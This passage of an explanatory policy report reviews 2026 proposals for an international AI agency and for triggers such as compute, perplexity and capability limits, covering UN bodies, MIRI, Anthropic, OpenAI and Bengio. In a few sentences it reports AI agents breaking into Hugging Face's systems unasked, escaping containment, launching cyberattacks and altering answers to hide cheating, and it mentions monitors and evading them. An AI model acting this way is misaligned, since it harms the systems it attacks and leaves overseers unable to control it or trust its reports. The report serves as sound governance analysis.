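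The Panel has 40 members, whom Guterres proposed to the Assembly early in 2026. Its job is to assess AI's effects and narrow the gap in knowledge between countries, and the Assembly asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Guterres presented the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July with its co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the Panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind.

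The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. The Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results or hold back the release of an AI model. The Panel resembles the IPCC, which has the least authority of the three bodies Guterres had named as models in 2023.

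The interim report estimated that scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up. The Panel presented its first findings about 30 months after that estimate, but only ten months after the Assembly created it. Governments had spent the other 20 months reaching the decision to create it. The Advisory Body estimated that an enforcement body would take more than 36 months to build, not counting the time governments would need to agree on it. If they agreed in December 2026, it would open after December 2029, close to the date by which Hassabis gave even odds of AGI.

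Guterres had meanwhile turned to other requests. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, he set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, reliable information and help for countries that lack AI capacity (UN News, 2025). Council members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In early July 2026, Guterres said he would urge the Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to spread skills, data and affordable computing. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported that his biggest concern was autonomous weapons.

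### September to November 2026

Guterres spoke more strongly about the danger in September. On the 16th he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Six days later, in his last General Assembly address as Secretary-General, he urged world leaders to regulate AI, according to Slodkowski's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

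In that speech Guterres said the power created by AI was "highly-concentrated" and "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences". According to Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, he thought the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, more than the technology itself.

Within a week, he had described AI as an existential threat and its power as highly concentrated, which closely resembles the Advisory Body's two-part condition of 2024. But concentrated power is only one reading of concentrated risk, and reporters described calls for regulation, safeguards and cooperation, not for the agency he had favoured in 2023. President Trump told the same Assembly that day that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. A renewed call for an agency would have had little chance of support from the United States,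 whose companies the agency would most need to inspect.

The Security Council met on 23 September at France's invitation. Stanciuc notes that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio argued for licensing frontier AI, and Altman for common standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video.

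Amodei told the Council that managing AI's risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Altman asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about incidents, according to ABC News. Such channels could give an agency evidence that AI had crossed some threshold, but the reported proposals did not include an international inspectorate or a level of AI at which one should begin.

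Guterres came closer to the subject at another Council debate, on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers accountable.

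Independent oversight could mean an agency or outside auditors under national laws. Guterres still did not say what would trigger it. He did ask for the tools a trigger would need, including shared methods for evaluating models, so that governments could at least argue about the same result. If the "baselines" turned out to be minimum safety requirements for every frontier system, no further threshold would be necessary, because oversight would apply as soon as a model counted as frontier.

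### Leaving the threshold to states

There is a legal reason for Guterres's approach. An international agency can inspect a company only if the country where it operates agrees or the Security Council imposes the inspection. A threshold chosen by UN officials or by OpenAI would not bind any state. Governments would find it harder to later disown a threshold they had negotiated themselves.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what people expect to gain, so scientists cannot settle it by testing a model. A country with few doctors, for example, may accept more risk from medical AI than a country with many. The Advisory Body thought it deeply unfair to let a few developers, or the countries that host them, make such decisions for everyone else. Its members also expected technical breakthroughs that would dramatically change AI. A numerical threshold written into a treaty in 2024 might have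 been out of date by 2026, whereas a general condition lets governments respond to dangers that nobody predicted.

If a condition has no measure, nobody can show that it has been met. Suppose the Panel reports that a new model finds flaws in power-grid software twice as quickly as the best human experts. One government says the risks are now more serious. Another, which hosts the developer, answers that the same model will help engineers repair the flaws, so the risks are about the same. Both can cite the report, and the 2024 condition doesn't settle which of them is right. Governments may agree only after a disaster, when, as the Advisory Body warned, the response could be too late.

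A vague condition can still work if someone has the authority to declare it met. The UN Charter lets the Security Council act on a "threat to the peace" without defining the phrase, and the Council votes on whether such a threat exists. The Advisory Body left the decision to states but did not specify any occasion when they must make it, so a government that opposes an agency can prevent one simply by keeping the question off the agenda.

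A procedure could fix this without taking the decision away from governments. The Assembly might ask the Panel to report each year on the three possible thresholds from 2024. If at least 27 of the 40 members found that AI had crossed one of them, the Assembly would have to vote within 90 days on whether to open treaty negotiations. Governments could still vote no, but they would have to do so publicly, with the evidence in front of them. The Panel's mandate would need to change, because the Panel currently avoids recommending policy.

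Guterres's campaign against autonomous weapons suggests that a clear threshold is not enough by itself to bring states to negotiate. He did name one for these weapons, which was that a machine selects and attacks people without human control. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that he wanted states to conclude a treaty banning such weapons by 2026. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, he was still asking them to start negotiations.

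## Other advocates: fixed compute limits, and the view that the moment has come

The UN's advisers left governments to decide when AI had become dangerous enough to need an agency. Some other advocates named an amount of training compute, in FLOP, that a treaty could adopt as its limit. Others concluded from what AI did in 2026 that it was time to act, though they disagree about who has to act first.

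### A ban set below existing models

The strictest compute limit comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to block the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think might take decades.

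They define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training instead. It treats any developer that exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says the model is for.

| Training run | What the draft requires |
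|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report in advance, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Suppose a university wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, which puts it in the monitored band. The university would have to give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all its code and training data, along with an estimate of the computation it planned to use. Inspectors from the United States and China would check at the data centre that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. Once training had begun, the technical body could ask for copies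 of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

These inspectors would have far more access to American and Chinese sites than the IAEA has under its voluntary agreements there. Under the draft, each country would check the other's work directly. The two would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto.

The limits are useful only if inspectors can find the chips, so owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team estimates that an undeclared cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

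A cheat could get round this by linking many small clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips, working together perfectly, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods that spread the work across many sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

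#### How the limits could change

The head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If researchers discovered a method that cut the computation needed for a given model by a factor of ten, the head could lower the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. Either Washington or Beijing could then restore the old limit a month later by withholding approval.

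This procedure is faster than anything the UN's advisers proposed, and it lets one official act before governments have finished debating. But the two governments with the most to gain from a higher limit still make the lasting decision.

#### Why the ban is so low

The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level in Biden's revoked order. It is also below the training compute of many models already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the team considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the team's count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

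Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but like Belfield they chose to limit training computation instead, because a developer can estimate it in advance. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. They judged models at this limit to be safe with the training methods of 2025, and wanted a margin of safety in case those methods improved.

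The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the limit after only one year, and the ban on large training runs would lose its effect within a few years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train, a step the paper calls controversial and "normally a bad idea".

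Companies could keep running the models they already have. Many of these have published weights that no government could recall, so the draft has a separate 10²³ limit on training them further. There are precedents for setting a limit below what countries already possess, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap dozens of large warships. But those navies knew what the ships could do. The MIRI team is asking governments to give up future models whose dangers and benefits are both uncertain.

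### A threshold meant to rise

Belfield also sets a compute threshold, but his is a hundred times higher than MIRI's and triggers scrutiny instead of a ban. He proposes national rules for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company planning such a run would notify its government and later, as the rules became stricter, submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. He estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be banned under MIRI's proposal, at twenty times the limit, but exempt from Belfield's rules because it used only a fifth of his threshold.

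The two figures would also move in opposite directions. MIRI's limit may have to fall as training becomes more efficient, because the team wants to keep AI below a fixed level of ability. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that regulators deal with only the few largest runs and smaller developers aren't burdened. He thinks international governance could then concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. But if the threshold rises while training becomes more efficient, a developer could eventually build something more dangerous than the first regulated models without having to notify anyone.

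His International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor whether countries kept to them. A company that crossed the threshold would answer first to its own government, whose work the agency would check. Countries could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. Belfield wants the agency to grow out of joint work by national AI safety institutes, starting with shared tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres, rather than wait for AI to reach a dangerous level.

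In an August 2023 report, Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave oversight of firms to national authorities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the report as *International governance of civilian AI: A jurisdictional certification approach*.

Certifying a state doesn't have to wait until AI reaches a dangerous level. An assessor can compare a country's licensing law with an international standard before anyone there has trained a model worth inspecting. Governments may also find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside their companies. But a good law can hide poor enforcement. A country might require safety tests for every large model but have a regulator with four employees who approve whatever the companies send them. The assessor would discover this only by looking at how the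 regulator had handled particular models, which would still require some of the companies' records.

### Anthropic in June 2026: a pause if others can prove they have stopped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its call for more caution on what was happening inside the company. Its paper *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 4 June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May, and that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

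They also described an experiment in which people and AI agents worked on the same AI research problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored each attempt by the share of that gap it closed. Two people closed about 23% in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Favaro and Clark concluded that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, but that it might do so before most institutions were ready.

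They thought slowing AI down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. They expected Anthropic to join a slowdown or a short pause if its closest rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner". This condition depends on what Anthropic's competitors do and whether it can be verified, and doesn't specify a level of AI capability.

Anthropic's condition gives a great deal of influence to whichever company is least willing to stop. If four laboratories near the frontier let inspectors confirm that they had paused and a fifth refused, the condition would not be met, and the four would have reason to start again. Favaro and Clark attached the condition for the same reason OpenAI later gave for shared limits: if only careful companies hold back, the careless ones benefit. They thought a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

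They wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they did not propose an answer to any of the three. They also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, which is longer than they believe we have.

Some coverage described a bolder proposal than the one Favaro and Clark made. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, although Favaro and Clark had asked for the option of one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* said Anthropic favoured braking "unilaterally", which is nearly the reverse of what they wrote, and its headline credited the company with proposing a watchdog when it had asked for ways to verify a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic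 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, by Gordon Goldstein, more accurately described an attempt at arms control among AI companies, which he thought might be imperative but would be difficult to achieve.

### Two September calls to act now

Over the same months, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his mind about timing. He had supported measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, which he considered insufficient but the most that seemed possible. In June, he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". His main example was the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find flaws in software.

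By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put the danger between March and September 2027.

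He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
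3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", given how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step in the plan has no conditions. The third, which is closest to an IAEA-style agency, has the least definite start because it depends on whether rival governments are willing and whether anyone can check what they do. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that it is safe. He did not ask companies to stop training.

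He also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 show the problems that researchers need to understand, so he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

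This reasoning suggests both a lower and an upper limit. AI has to be capable enough to teach researchers something, but not so capable that a mistake would be catastrophic. MIRI's draft has no lower limit, since MIRI thinks extra time is useful whenever it comes. MIRI wants years to work on alignment, unemployment and concentrated power, and the last two can be worked on without a dangerous model to study.

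Yoshua Bengio, who spoke before Altman at the Security Council on 23 September, wanted governments to make the decision instead of companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the members that "we must act now to correct the trajectory". He cited what AI agents had done in recent months, including escaping their containment, launching coordinated cyberattacks and altering answers to hide their cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent".

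He asked states to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, require liability insurance, and share a common definition of AI incidents. International agreements would guarantee the technical solutions. He gave no compute figure and did not propose a particular agency.

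Bengio's rule resembles the one Altman set out at the same meeting, that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under control. Unlike Altman, Bengio said who should judge that case. His standard is demanding, because experts who insisted on proof of safety could never license a frontier model. If they accepted a reasonable argument instead, they would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and governments might want to settle that question before leaving licensing decisions to the experts.

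He also rejected the condition that Anthropic had attached to a pause. He told the Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and replied, "They can." He thought the race resulted from their own choices. But he said nobody should count on them to stop, which is why he wanted licences.

Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, ABC News reported. Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The speed limits are the closest he came to a capability trigger. For the international step, he now named China as the country to negotiate with, and wanted the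 United States to keep its export controls in place during negotiations.

In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. One can want the option while believing that the conditions for using it do not exist, but calling a pause "undesirable" is a stronger claim.

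### How early to act

The case for acting before AI is dangerous rests partly on how slowly institutions develop. The IAEA took twelve years to create, and the UN's advisers estimated that an AI body with enforcement powers would take more than three. Favaro and Clark said Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. If the trend they described continued for three years, that length would double nine times, to about 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A government that waits for a clear danger before it starts negotiating is relying on the trend to end sooner, which it may well do.

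Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could carry a model past a danger level with little warning. A limit set just below that level would then fail, so it would need to be far lower to have a chance of working.

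They add that waiting makes the inspectors' job harder. While existing models are harmless, an agency only has to stop people from training dangerous ones. Once a dangerous model exists, the agency also has to monitor how people use it, which requires much more intrusive checks on ordinary computing. In August 2025 the team thought existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 suggest that this was already changing, so an agreement that controls only training would protect less in late 2026 than when they drafted it.

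But a low limit has large and certain drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, burden industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. The exemptions they allow might save a specialised medical system, but they would do less to preserve the benefits Amodei expects, such as cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, if those benefits come from general-purpose models. In response to calls for a pause, Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

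A lower limit means that a leading country gives up more by joining and could gain more by staying out while others comply. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would not stifle something he expected to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that at the Council's meeting the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance. MIRI's draft cannot work without both countries. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

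Scher and colleagues propose offering members access to AI chips and threatening holdouts with sanctions, and Belfield's proposal also relies on chips. Like the access offered by Altman's forum, these incentives would do little to persuade the United States to join, because its companies design most of the world's AI chips. They will also have less influence on China as it builds its own supply.

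The argument about slow institutions does not by itself require a ban at a low threshold. Governments could start counting chips and training inspectors under a threshold as high as Belfield's, and keep the power to lower it quickly. The MIRI team similarly proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. States would give up much less at the start, and an agency would already exist if a dangerous model appeared. But the model might appear while the agency could still only collect reports, and by then the developer would have a valuable product and a government reluctant to lose it.

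## Can the threshold be measured? Compute, perplexity and capability tests

Advocates of an AI agency disagree about what the threshold should measure as well as how high to set it. Belfield and the MIRI team would count training compute, while Hassabis would use benchmark scores. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that compute was easier to measure but capability was more accurate, and in November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity. The choice affects how early an inspector can act. A developer can estimate compute first, track perplexity while the model is learning from text, and test the finished model last.

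### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

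training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer chooses the parameter and token counts before the run begins.

Even this simple rule needs a careful definition, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the MIRI team's figure. The result would be 6 × 10²⁵ if all 671 billion were counted, which is eighteen times as much and well over the European Union's threshold. The smaller figure is right because it includes only operations that take place, but a treaty would have to specify that method.

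Lawmakers have so far put the line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Rule | Line | What a developer must do above it | The example model (1.2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Over the line |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety-test results to the federal government | Under |
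| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | Under |

The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous with far less computing.

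### The same ability from less compute

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The MIRI team cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a developer could match the example model a year later with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about two years of progress.

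Released models show the same drift. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Yet the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5 on the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines results from many benchmarks, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.8. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.

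The higher threshold may already miss some leading models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said these included models that had advanced the frontier. Those models would fall outside both SB 53 and Belfield's proposed rules, unless his figures leave out later training that California counts.

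Training after pretraining has become a large source of progress. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), where it attempts tasks such as coding problems and whatever led to success is reinforced. OpenAI used RL to build o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, up from GPT-4o's 128 seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

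Regulators can add the computation used in RL to the training total, as California does, but not the computation a model uses to reason for its users, which happens after training. Writing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹⁶. The extra reasoning may turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the model's training compute stays the same.

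### Perplexity: how well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures what a developer got out of pretraining rather than how much computing went in, so it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger machines. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the loss, and perplexity follows from it:

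loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to the next three tokens in a text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92. Their average, the loss, is 1.00, and the perplexity is 2.71. The model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.71 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text because human writing is not fully predictable.

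Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that AI companies use this measure to compare their models and set limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, acknowledging that this would show competitors where the company stood. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase, and the company had kept it out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5.

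The table combines the losses listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) with the abilities Pachocki linked to them, as reported in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026).

| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | OpenAI's newest models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
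| 0.76 | 2.14 | An unnamed model | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | A forecast | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki could not name |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that RL, prompting and similar methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If he is right, a limit on loss would restrain the main source of surprising abilities. It would also avoid a problem with OpenAI's other condition, recursive self-improvement. Better pretraining would lower the loss whether people or machines had invented it, so nobody would have to work out how much of the research AI had done.

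He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. For instance, companies might stop at a loss of 0.72 until they had a monitor that did not depend on models writing down their reasoning honestly. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

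Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. There may be little time to decide. Cotra and Denain, of the AI-testing organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take a developer roughly three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the new one.

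Part of that acceleration could be an artefact of the test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Recent models have also trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* presents evidence against this last explanation. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had strongly correlated scores on code, web text and a miscellaneous set.

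### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 120 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses are 1.20 and 0.92, although neither predicts better. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

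Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this problem. Both models in the example would score 0.30 per character. Ivanov used this kind of correction.

The choice of text is harder to standardise. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the levels. A shared text would solve this only if it stayed secret, like the tests Hassabis proposed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could make a shared test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That seems right for the measurement itself, but the companies would have to trust the third party with their unreleased models.

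Pachocki acknowledged that it is difficult to compare companies and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. No testing body can remove the second problem. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test would eliminate 38% of the remaining avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Equal steps in loss could therefore correspond to very different gains in ability, and the gains may get larger as models approach the minimum.

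### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out RL. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's index of general capability. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

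| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI gives similar figures for the four OpenAI models (128, 142, 147 and 137), so the result does not depend on Anthropic's scoring.

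The gap is even wider over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, which is 26 points higher than GPT-4. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to restrain this progress, although it would have caught the large improvement in pretraining in 2026.

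Ivanov estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how fast their capability scores rose when loss stayed the same. They rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading closed models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap has pushed every company to put more effort into later training.

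Kaplan also objected that a cap could shift research towards RL, which he thought might carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed tracking loss alongside how capable the model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

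Kaplan also thought that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but might not know how to judge a company that changed its tokens for some plausible reason or trained its model to predict several tokens at once.

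A cap would also not stop researchers from discovering better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also takes this point from Anthropic's reply. If companies held their loss at 0.75 for a year but kept doing research, a company that then left the agreement might reach 0.60 in a single training run. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into pretraining methods too. They still favour a cap, even the version Pachocki described, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay has value even if companies later make up some of the lost progress.

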